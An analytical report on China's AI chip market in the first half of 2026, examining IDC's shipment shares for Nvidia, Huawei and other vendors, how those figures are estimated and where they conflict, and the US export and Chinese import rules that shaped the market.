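# China's AI chip market in the first half of 2026: Nvidia's fall to 34%, Huawei's rise to 28%, and the shift to domestic chips

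## AI accelerators, their makers and how IDC counts them

Nvidia's share of the AI accelerators shipped to data centers in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while that of its Chinese rival Huawei reached 28%. The figures come from a report by the market researcher IDC that Reuters saw and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarized in English.

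An AI accelerator is a processor for training or running AI models. Companies usually buy accelerators on cards or inside servers. An accelerator works alongside a central processor (CPU) and takes over multiplying the very large tables of numbers that make up most of an AI model. A CPU has a few dozen cores that work through varied instructions quickly, while an accelerator performs many thousands of simple multiplications at once.

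### Training, inference and memory

Training means making a model from data. The chips run a batch of text or images through the model, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to slightly reduce the error. They repeat this millions of times. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each weight per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 475 years. Ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days if they shared the work perfectly.

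When many chips train a model together, they have to combine their adjustments after each step before the next can start, so slow links between them leave expensive processors idle. The wiring inside and between servers therefore matters in training almost as much as the chips do.

Inference means running the finished model, and here the bottleneck is often somewhere else. To write one token, the same 100-billion-weight model needs roughly two operations per weight, which the chip above completes in half a millisecond. But the chip also has to fetch all those weights from memory. At one byte each they take up 100 gigabytes, and a memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes a second needs 25 milliseconds to supply them, fifty times as long as the arithmetic. Operators narrow the gap by answering many users at once, since a single reading of the weights then serves all of them. (Processing a user's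 prompt is different: the chip handles many tokens together, and arithmetic is the limit again.)

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, relieves this bottleneck. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. A chip with modest computing speed and a lot of fast HBM can work well for inference even if it is a poor choice for training, so a single performance figure is not enough to judge it.

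IDC's analysts also consider the links between chips important. They see competition in China shifting from the speed of single chips to how well whole systems work, according to 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, a Taiwanese account of the Reuters story. A seller with a weaker chip can make up some of the difference by connecting more chips, though this uses more electricity and floor space.

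### GPUs and other designs

IDC divides accelerators into GPUs and non-GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, was originally a chip for drawing images, which, like AI work, involves doing the same calculation on many numbers at once. Nvidia made its GPUs programmable for other purposes and supplied the CUDA software, for which developers then wrote much of the world's AI code. Nvidia's H200 data-center chip is a GPU. Non-GPU accelerators are designed around the operations of AI models rather than graphics, and Huawei's Ascend is the main Chinese example.

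IDC's release *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) defines a GPU as a processor specialized for rendering images that may also do general-purpose computing. Its "other accelerated" server category covers ASICs, which are chips with a fixed purpose that can't be reconfigured after manufacture, and FPGAs, which the customer configures after buying them.

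The line between GPUs and other AI chips is partly a matter of classification. Nvidia's H200 has no display output, and it does most of its AI arithmetic in units that only multiply matrices, much as Huawei's Ascend does. Developers can write their own programs for an Ascend, much as they can for a GPU. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, calls its product a PPU, or parallel processing unit. That name would suit a GPU equally well, but IDC counts the chip as non-GPU. IDC's accelerator taxonomy, which IDC (2024) revised for the first time in five years, has a "hybrid/composite" class for designs that fit nowhere else.

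劉 describes non-GPU chips as typically serving particular AI tasks, such as running finished models, and IDC has observed that training large models relied heavily on GPUs. But the split between GPU and non-GPU chips doesn't fully match the split between training and inference, since Huawei sells its Ascend chips for both. Because Huawei, T-Head and two other Chinese companies dominate the non-GPU class, a rise in non-GPU shipments in China is largely a rise in shipments by Chinese companies.

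### Sellers and buyers

Eight companies matter most here. US export rules and Chinese import rules since 2022 have limited what the two American ones can sell.

| Company | What it is | Its accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | American chip designer, the world's largest seller of AI chips | GPUs, including the H20 and the stronger H200 |
| AMD | American designer of CPUs and GPUs | Instinct GPUs |
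| Huawei | Privately held Chinese maker of telecom equipment and phones | Ascend |
| T-Head | Chip-design arm of the internet company Alibaba | Zhenwu PPU |
| Cambricon | Shanghai-listed specialist in AI chips | Siyuan |
| Kunlunxin | Chip arm of the search company Baidu | Kunlun |
| Hygon | Shanghai-listed maker of server CPUs | DCU, a general-purpose parallel processor |
| Moore Threads | Beijing company whose founder once ran Nvidia's China business | GPUs for graphics and AI |

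AMD is a minor seller in China. IDC put Nvidia's full-year 2025 share at 55% and Chinese makers' at nearly 41%, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). That leaves about 4% for AMD.

The main buyers are internet companies, telecom operators and government bodies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the country's largest buyer of servers, according to *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) by the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, is another large buyer; its executives said in June that they would bring in more domestic chips in the second half of the year, according to 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Telecom operators and technology companies run Ascend chips in large clusters, according to Ma's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (2026) in the state newspaper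 China Daily.

Government demand is harder to see in a list of customers because much of it passes through cloud providers. IDC cites a survey by the China Academy of Information and Communication Technology, a state research institute, in which more than 80% of provincial and city government units ran their large-model services on dedicated government clouds. In these cases, the cloud operator may take delivery of the chips rather than the government unit.

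For some chipmakers, the largest customer is their own corporate group. Alibaba Cloud runs several clusters of 10,000 chips made by T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, and uses them to serve more than 400 clients, including State Grid, China's main electricity network. He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Ma that T-Head leads in shipments because of an early start and "massive internal demand". Analysts can count the chips that move between parts of Alibaba, but they have to guess at a market price because no outside buyer paid for them.

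### How IDC arrives at a number

International Data Corporation (IDC) is an American company that has sold research on technology markets for more than 60 years. IDC says it has more than 1,300 analysts covering over 110 countries. Its best-known products are "trackers", regular estimates of how much each vendor sold in a market, which are sold by subscription.

IDC publishes little about how it estimates shipments. Its public page, *Research methodologies*, lists the kinds of report it sells but gives no estimation procedure. Ullrich Loeffler, then head of IDC in Australia and New Zealand, gave a fuller account in an interview for ChannelLife New Zealand's *We examine how IDC operates in NZ* (2015). Analysts collect data from vendors, from distributors and resellers, and from the organizations that use the products. They check the answers against each other within the country, and a parallel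 process checks them again at the regional level. Vendors then pay to see their own share and their competitors'. The cross-checks matter because some companies have even tied executives' bonuses to the results, which can give a vendor a motive to inflate its own figure.

Other firms work in much the same way. VDC Research's *Research Methodology* describes bottom-up and top-down models based on interviews with vendors and users, checks with the sales channel, and company filings. For AI chips, a bottom-up estimate adds up what each vendor appears to have delivered. A top-down estimate can start from a limit on supply. If a factory processed 10,000 silicon wafers for a chip and got 50 working chips from each, the vendor cannot have shipped more than 500,000 new chips. When the two estimates differ, the analyst has to decide which inputs to distrust. The method works best where companies publish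 accounts and talk freely. Huawei has no listed shares and is under US sanctions, and much of the trade in Nvidia chips in China is politically sensitive, so IDC's inputs are probably weaker for this market than for laptops.

Even with accurate data, shipment figures depend on the point at which a chip is counted. An accelerator may pass from the chip company to a server maker, then to a distributor, and then to a data center. In its definitions for personal computers, IDC distinguishes "sales in", "sales through" and "sales out", which are roughly the points at which goods enter the channel, move along it and reach the customer. It defines the grey market separately. When stock builds up along the way, the choice of counting point can determine which half-year a sale falls in. This matters most for products that customers rush to buy before a rule changes.

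IDC's worldwide server tracker does not count a server as accelerated if the user bought the accelerator directly from its vendor and installed it afterwards, as Seminara and Fernandez (2026) explain. If the China count follows that rule, it misses these accelerators altogether. But it may not follow the rule, because IDC's accelerator taxonomy recognizes "end user installed" as a separate type of shipment. IDC also did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300, Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

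### Units, revenue and computing power

The 34% and 28% are shares of units, not of revenue or computing capacity, as Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) warns. To compare capacity, analysts convert different chips into a common unit, most often the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2022 that performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This is the chip's "dense" rate. The advertised rate is twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip zeros. A chip with a quarter of the H100's dense rate is 0.25 H100-equivalents.

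Suppose company A sells 400 chips, each as powerful as an H100, for $20,000 each, and company B sells 600 chips, each a quarter as powerful, for $10,000 each.

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) |
| Revenue | $8 million (57%) | $6 million (43%) |
| Computing power | 400 H100-equivalents (73%) | 150 H100-equivalents (27%) |

B leads the market in the first line and has about a quarter of it in the last. The conversion is imperfect too, because it counts only arithmetic speed. If B's chips had memory as fast as A's, they would do better in much inference work than 27% implies.

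Shipments and revenue can also move in opposite directions. Stolarski and colleagues found that worldwide shipments of servers with GPUs fell 10.8% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, but revenue grew 28% because the average price rose from about $118,600 to about $170,200. Vendors attributed the increase mainly to memory prices and component shortages, so revenue is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since part of the extra money paid for no extra computing.

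Ma quotes IDC figures that put China's AI server market at $16 billion and 1.9 million units in the first half of 2025. If both figures cover the same equipment and the units are accelerators, server spending averaged about $8,400 per accelerator. A top Nvidia chip alone costs well over $20,000, so the total would have to include many cheap cards, each of which counts as much toward market share as the most powerful processor.

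Researchers who define the market differently get different shares. For 2025, the investment bank Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at about 40%, according to TrendForce, while IDC put it at 55%. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* counts only "high-end cloud" accelerators, excluding cheaper cards, and forecasts that Huawei will take more than half of the domestic market in 2026.

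## IDC's figures for the first half of 2026

Reuters reported IDC's figures on October 13, 2026, after its journalists saw a copy of the report. 凤凰网, TechNode, Radar Digital and 劉 repeated the figures within a week, but all four relied on Reuters, so their agreement is not further evidence that the numbers are right. A reporter at the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily also saw IDC data. That article, which 东方财富网 republished on October 14, gives the same totals for Nvidia and Huawei, plus several numbers for smaller vendors. Because the totals match, the two newsrooms probably didn't misread them, but both relied on one company's estimates.

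IDC's figures for 2025 also came out through Reuters, in an April 1 story by Pan and Chen (2026) based on another IDC report. Reuters then corrected the story to clarify an attribution, but the main totals in the corrected version match those in the copy that Khaleej Times printed.

### The published numbers

An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published ones.

| | Units, first half of 2026 | Share | Change from first half of 2025 | Units, all of 2025 | Share, 2025 |
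|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 2,008,000 | 100% | about +5%* | about 4 million | 100% |
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | −44% | about 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | up from more than 300,000 | about 812,000 | 20%* |
| T-Head | 133,000 | 7% | not published | about 265,000 | 7%* |
| Cambricon | 50,000 to 100,000 | 5% | not published | about 116,000 | 3%* |
| Kunlunxin | 50,000 to 100,000 | 4% | not published | about 116,000 | 3%* |
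| Hygon | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3% | not published | about 80,000* | 2%* |
| Moore Threads | 50,000 to 100,000 | not published | not published | not published | not published |
| AMD | not published | not published | not published | about 160,000 | 4% |
| All Chinese vendors | not published | not published | not published | about 1.65 million | 41% |
| GPUs | 991,000 | 49%* | −26% | not published | not published |
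| Non-GPU chips | 1,016,000 | 51%* | almost +80% | not published | not published |

Before rounding, Nvidia's share was 33.8% and Huawei's was 28.49%. Huawei was therefore 5.3 percentage points, or 106,000 chips, behind Nvidia, slightly less than the 6-point gap between the published percentages.

The October accounts don't give a combined total for Chinese vendors, the figure that led the coverage in April. Vendors other than Nvidia, including AMD, shipped 1.33 million accelerators, or 66% of the market. If AMD kept up its 2025 pace of about 80,000 every six months, Chinese companies shipped about 1.25 million, or 62% of the market, up from 41% in 2025 as a whole.

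Hygon's share of all vendors' shipments was about 2% in 2025 and 3% in the October figure. Khaleej Times gives Hygon 5% for 2025, but that is a share of Chinese vendors' shipments only, so it can't be compared directly with the 3%. Khaleej Times also gives two young GPU companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, 4% and 3% of Chinese vendors' shipments, or about 66,000 and 50,000 cards for the year.

Shipments grew in the first half at nine of the 11 Chinese companies that IDC tracks. Press accounts don't name the other two, but T-Head may be one of them. It shipped 133,000 chips, almost exactly half its 2025 total, so if that was more than in the first half of 2025, it was no more than in the second half. T-Head's share of the whole market stayed just under 7%. Cambricon shipped nearly as many chips in six months as in all of 2025.

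### Working back to the first half of 2025

IDC's growth rates allow a rough estimate of the market a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000 units, which implies that it shipped about 1.21 million units in the same period of 2025.

| | First half of 2026 | Calculation | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | ÷ 0.56 | 1.21 million |
| GPUs | 991,000 | ÷ 0.74 | 1.34 million |
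| Non-GPU chips | 1,016,000 | ÷ 1.80 | 0.56 million |
| All accelerators | 2,008,000 | GPUs plus non-GPU chips | 1.90 million |

On these numbers Nvidia had about 64% of the market in the first half of 2025, and it lost 30 points in a year. The market as a whole grew by about 5.5%. (The published percentages are rounded, so the true growth rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 6%.)

That is slow growth for AI hardware in 2026, and weak demand is probably not the reason. According to 东方财富网, managers at Biren, another Chinese GPU company, told a Goldman Sachs conference in May that the supply of computing power couldn't keep up with the use of AI models, so cloud providers were keen to test new Chinese GPUs. Biren has an interest in saying this because it sells such chips, but its account fits a market in which buyers lost more than half a million Nvidia chips and had to replace them before they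 could expand. Because chips differ so much in computing power, total capacity could have risen much more than the 5.5% rise in the number of chips, or it could have fallen.

Nvidia's lost share came about equally from its own shrinking shipments and its rivals' growth. If Nvidia had kept shipping 1.21 million chips while everyone else grew as they did, its share would have dropped to about 48%. If the others had stayed at their old level of 0.69 million while Nvidia shrank to 678,000, its share would have been about 49%. Neither change alone would have cost Nvidia first place or brought its share near 34%.

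Huawei accounted for well under half of the growth in shipments by Nvidia's competitors, a smaller part than the headlines suggest. Together, those competitors shipped about 640,000 more accelerators than a year earlier. Huawei added at most 272,000 of these, since it started from "more than 300,000". It had 43% of non-Nvidia shipments in the first half of 2026 and about the same share or a larger one a year earlier, so it gained on Nvidia by growing roughly as fast as Nvidia's other competitors.

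### The second half of 2025

Subtracting IDC's figures for the first half of 2025 from its full-year figures gives the second half, provided that the April and October reports count the same things. The yearly total used here is 4.01 million cards, the sum of the three groups in the April report.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 1.90 million | 2.11 million | 2.01 million |
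| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 0.68 million |
| Nvidia's share | 64% | 47% | 34% |
| All other vendors | 0.69 million | 1.12 million | 1.33 million |
| Huawei | 0.30 to 0.40 million | 0.41 to 0.51 million | 0.57 million |

Huawei's figure is a range because 东方财富网 uses a Chinese phrase for "more than 300,000" that normally implies fewer than 400,000. Nvidia's 47% is also uncertain, because IDC gives its yearly figure as "around 2.2 million". If that means between 2.15 and 2.25 million, Nvidia's share for the second half could be anywhere from 44% to 50%.

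The yearly average of 55% therefore obscures how steeply Nvidia's share fell during 2025. Comparing that average with 34% gives a drop of 21 points, which understates the change over one year. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell by about 30 points. Its rivals' combined share had probably already overtaken its own in the second half of 2025, months before Reuters described Chinese vendors as having captured nearly half of the market.

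The other vendors' growth also slowed. Their shipments rose by about 420,000 chips from the first half of 2025 to the second, but by only about 210,000 in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell by more than 300,000 in the first half of 2026, so the whole market shrank by around 5% from the previous half-year. Little can be concluded from these changes alone, because Chinese buyers may take more deliveries late in the year, and two years of data are too few to correct for a seasonal pattern. Shipments from the other vendors rose by about 90% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, a comparison that avoids the seasonal problem.

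### Whether the two reports count the same things

The April story describes an "AI accelerator server market" and counts "cards", although it switches to "AI chips" for Huawei. The October accounts describe data-center AI chips. Neither includes IDC's definition. The Chinese summaries are also inconsistent. 凤凰网 and 东方财富网 both give the figure 678,000, but the first uses the counting word for chips and the second the one for cards. The choice of unit could affect the totals, since some cards carry two processors. A "data-center" count might also include cards that customers install themselves, which a "server market" count might leave out.

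The best evidence that the series match is that the October growth rates imply 1.90 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, the same as the 1.9 million units in the older IDC figure that China Daily quoted. If IDC had widened its definition between the two reports, the October figures should point back to a larger market than the one it had already published. (The match also suggests that the units in China Daily's article were indeed accelerators rather than whole servers.)

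Huawei's figures are also consistent. Subtracting the 300,000 to 400,000 chips for the first half of 2025 from its total for the year leaves 412,000 to 512,000 for the second half, which is between its figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. A change of definition would probably have caused a jump. But IDC may have revised its 2025 estimates after April, as trackers often do when they get better data, and a revision of 100,000 Nvidia chips would change the 47% figure by several percentage points.

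DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts only "high-end" cloud accelerators. It estimates that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 0.9 million in 2025, when IDC counted 1.65 million. The difference of 750,000 is presumably mostly cheaper cards. IDC's figure for Huawei alone, 812,000, is 90% of DIGITIMES's total for all Chinese companies, so either some of the extra chips in IDC's count are Huawei's or DIGITIMES has a lower estimate for Huawei. A growth rate from one firm therefore can't be applied to a total from the other.

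### GPUs fall behind other designs

Non-GPU chips outsold GPUs for the first time, by 1.016 million to 991,000, according to 劉. A year earlier, GPUs had made up about 70% of shipments.

Non-GPU chips lead by only 25,000 units, and that lead depends on how IDC classifies vendors. Caixin Global (2026) calls Cambricon one of the country's three leading GPU developers, together with Hygon and Moore Threads, while IDC lists it among the main sellers of non-GPU chips. Cambricon's 5% share means it shipped at least 90,000 chips. Counting them as GPUs would put GPUs back in front, by about 1.08 million to 0.93 million. Reclassifying T-Head or Kunlunxin would also put GPUs ahead. The crossover is therefore a weak milestone, but the trend is strong, since the gap between the two classes narrowed greatly in a year under either classification.

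Nvidia's fall in share also doesn't mean that Chinese buyers are abandoning GPUs. Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs, so subtracting them from the GPU total leaves the GPUs from all other vendors.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 1.34 million | 0.99 million |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.68 million |
| Other vendors' GPUs | about 0.13 million | 0.31 million |

The 0.13 million is the difference between two rounded estimates, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.11 million to 0.15 million. Even at the top of that range, other vendors' GPUs more than doubled, while non-GPU chips grew by almost 80%. The vendor figures suggest that Nvidia shrank and almost everyone else grew, whatever the design of their chips. Non-GPU chips gained most in absolute numbers largely because Huawei, the biggest of the growing companies, makes them. This is a simpler description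 than the one from Radar Digital, which reads IDC's full-year projection as a sign that the market's growth may stay concentrated in "alternative architectures".

### Numbers that do not fit together

IDC's two classes add up to 2.007 million, 1,000 short of the total because of rounding. A bigger discrepancy concerns the claim by both 劉 and Radar Digital that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon have 95% of the non-GPU market.

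The four companies' published figures add up to less than 95% of the non-GPU class. That share would be 965,000 of the class's 1.016 million chips, or 48% of all accelerators. The companies' published shares of all accelerators are 28%, 7%, 4% and 5%, which total 44%, or at most 45% allowing for rounding. Huawei and T-Head together shipped 705,000 chips. Even if Cambricon and Kunlunxin shipped as many as their rounded shares permit, the four companies' total would be about 906,000, or 89% of the non-GPU class. 东方财富网 gives an upper limit of 100,000 for Cambricon, which lowers this to 88%, so at least 60,000 of the 965,000 chips are unaccounted for.

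There are several possible reasons:

- IDC may have measured the 95% in revenue, which would give more weight to Huawei's expensive chips than to cheap cards from small vendors.
- The 95% may belong to 2025. In that year the four shipped 1.31 million of the 1.65 million Chinese cards. Leaving out Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, which sell GPUs, raises their share of the remainder to 90%, and leaving out the GPU makers among the unnamed vendors would bring it closer to 95%.
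- IDC may class Hygon's chips as non-GPU, with Reuters or IDC omitting the company from the list. Five companies could just reach 95%, but only if the three smallest all shipped nearly as much as rounding allows.

The second reason seems the most natural because it doesn't depend on an odd classification, but the published accounts don't confirm it. Whichever reason is right, "about 87%" is a safer figure than 95% for the four companies' share of non-GPU units in the first half of 2026.

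The bottom of the ranking is also puzzling. The six companies with published shares account for 81% of the market. The remaining 19% is about 380,000 chips, more than the combined shipments of T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. Moore Threads comes just after Hygon in Southern Metropolis Daily's list, so it probably shipped between 50,000 and 70,000. That leaves around 320,000 for AMD and the five Chinese companies unnamed in the October accounts.

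The newspaper put four companies in the range from 50,000 to 100,000 accelerators, which implies that those five each shipped fewer than 50,000. If AMD kept to its 2025 pace of 80,000, however, the five would need to average about 48,000, so nearly all of them would have to be just under 50,000. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, which are probably among the five, shipped only 66,000 and 50,000 in all of 2025. Every small vendor may have roughly doubled its sales. Alternatively, IDC's total may include sellers outside its list of 11 Chinese companies, or AMD may have sold far more in China than it did the year before. If AMD shipped more than 133,000 accelerators, it was the third-largest vendor, but readers could not tell this from the published figures.

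### What IDC did not disclose

The most serious omission is a breakdown of Nvidia's 678,000 chips by product. Nvidia did not answer Reuters's request for comment. The total could include both legally licensed and smuggled data-center chips, and perhaps gaming and workstation GPUs, of which Chinese companies reportedly bought about a million. These products differ greatly in price and capability, and some readers would not count a gaming card as a data-center accelerator.

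Nvidia's lead over Huawei depends on this. If 106,000 of Nvidia's units, fewer than one in six, should not have been counted, the two companies would be level at about 30% each. If half of Nvidia's units should not have been counted, Huawei would lead by 34% to 20%. If IDC instead missed 200,000 smuggled Nvidia chips that reached Chinese data centers, Nvidia's true share would be about 40% and Huawei's 26%.

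The published accounts also contain no margin of error. Nvidia's lead would disappear if IDC had overestimated its shipments by 8.5% and underestimated Huawei's by the same proportion. Errors of that size are plausible, since Bernstein and IDC were 15 points apart on Nvidia's share for 2025, though their definitions may differ. The 44% fall in Nvidia's shipments is more reliable than its exact share, because an error that IDC made in the same proportion in both years would cancel out unless the mix of products changed. For example, if IDC tracked official sales of data-center chips closely but grey-market sales poorly, it would exaggerate Nvidia's decline if buyers moved from official to grey-market chips.

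## US export rules and Chinese import rules since 2022

The US government has restricted Nvidia's sales to China since 2022. Since mid-2025 the Chinese government has also discouraged or blocked many of the chips that the US still permits, so Nvidia's strongest legal products now need the consent of both governments.

The dates and limits of the US restrictions are much more certain than those of the Chinese ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, publishes most of its rules in the Federal Register and explains the reasons for them. Chinese officials have mostly instructed companies in private, and outsiders know of these instructions through journalists' unnamed sources.

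### The 2022 and 2023 rules

The bureau released its first rule on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license for export to China if it reached both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used data-center chip, reached both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold them legally in China for about a year.

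The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route when it took effect on November 17, 2023. It removed the test for links between chips and based the limits on computing performance alone, so the A800 and H800 now needed licenses too. For China it set a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse an application unless there is an unusual reason to grant it.

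The 2023 rule also required exporters to get a license before sending a controlled chip to a company headquartered in China, even if the chip was going to a data center in another country. The bureau said it was worried that Chinese companies would set up cloud servers abroad and train their models there. The rule did not clearly address Chinese companies renting time on someone else's chips, an issue that came up again in 2026.

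Commenting on the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting US products at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

### How the thresholds work

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

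TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The speed is the chip's peak dense rate. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying the speed by the length gives roughly the same score at each length. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

The bureau added performance density because a company could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by selling several small chips in place of one large one. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only area made with modern, non-planar transistors. A small chip with a modest TPP can therefore need a license if its performance density is high.

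For data-center chips, the 2023 limits are as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | License, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | License, or advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | License, or advance notice to the bureau |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below all four thresholds. It uses the same silicon design as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled.

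| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP (the line above × 8) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Chip area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold for the strictest treatment. The H20's TPP is above 1,600, so its density matters, but its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 in the last row of the limits. Its TPP is also 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 line, at which it would have needed a license or advance notice.

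Neither measure includes memory speed. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 trillion bytes a second, against 3.35 trillion for the H100, so it could match or beat the H100 in some inference work even though its score under the formula was only 15% of the H100's.

Gaming chips are exempt from these controls if their TPP is below 4,800 and the company neither designs nor markets them for data centers. The density tests do not apply to them. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, while the RTX 5090 D, which Nvidia made for China, has a TPP of 4,750. The 5090 D's chip measures about 750 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.3. If Nvidia sold the same chip as a data-center product, it would need a license that the bureau normally refuses. The exemption depends on how the seller designs and markets the card, so the classification stays the same even if a buyer installs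 a thousand of them in a data center.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a license until April 9, 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, which the TPP formula had left out. The government imposed the requirement through a notice to Nvidia rather than a published rule. Such a notice binds the company immediately and involves no public comments. The public learned of this one from Nvidia's disclosure to investors.

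The US government reversed course within about three months. Nvidia announced in mid-July that officials had assured it of licenses, and the first ones were issued in August. President Trump confirmed that month that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, although no published regulation provided for this arrangement at the time. The license requirement remained in place, so officials could stop granting licenses again without amending any rule.

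By then Beijing had also raised objections. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied it. In August Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September they reportedly told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card for the Chinese market that needed no US license. AP's *How Huawei plans to outperform global tech leaders with less powerful chips*, published that month, also mentions reports that the government had told companies to stop buying some American chips.

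Officials set stricter rules for state-funded data centers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new ones could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case about projects further along. Beijing did not publish this guidance, and its reach is hard to judge because it is unclear from the reports whether a cloud operator's data center counts as state-funded when the state is its main customer.

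### Permission for the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing power, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. The H200 still needs a license, but officials now review applications case by case, rather than presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This time the bureau included memory in the published test. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000,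 is far above it.

The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions, of which these affect the number of chips most:

- Exports must not delay any order from a US customer or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- The total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau may be no more than half of what the company has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
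- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there before export.
- The buyer must not be a military user, must screen its own cloud customers, and must keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant also has to list the intended remote users from China and six other countries.

The new policy covers only products that were already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia can't design a new chip for China just under the 21,000 line, the way it designed the H800 and H20 to fit earlier limits.

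The US collects the fee through an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US tariffs on chips with the same performance limits rose alongside the rule. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, and the laboratory test must also take place there. The chips must therefore enter the United States before going to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route and puts the tariff at 25%.

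Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the bureau's announcement of the rule (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. These figures come from records that a House of Representatives committee released in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

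| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Total of these | 272,000 | 300,000 |

The article doesn't identify the buyer, the seller or both for the other 307,000 or so chips. AMD had approval for at least 300,000 chips, almost twice as many as IDC counted for it in China in all of 2025. But the tables, dated May 11, label the transactions "Approved, not shipped", so they aren't evidence that AMD's sales had grown.

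### Beijing's import approvals

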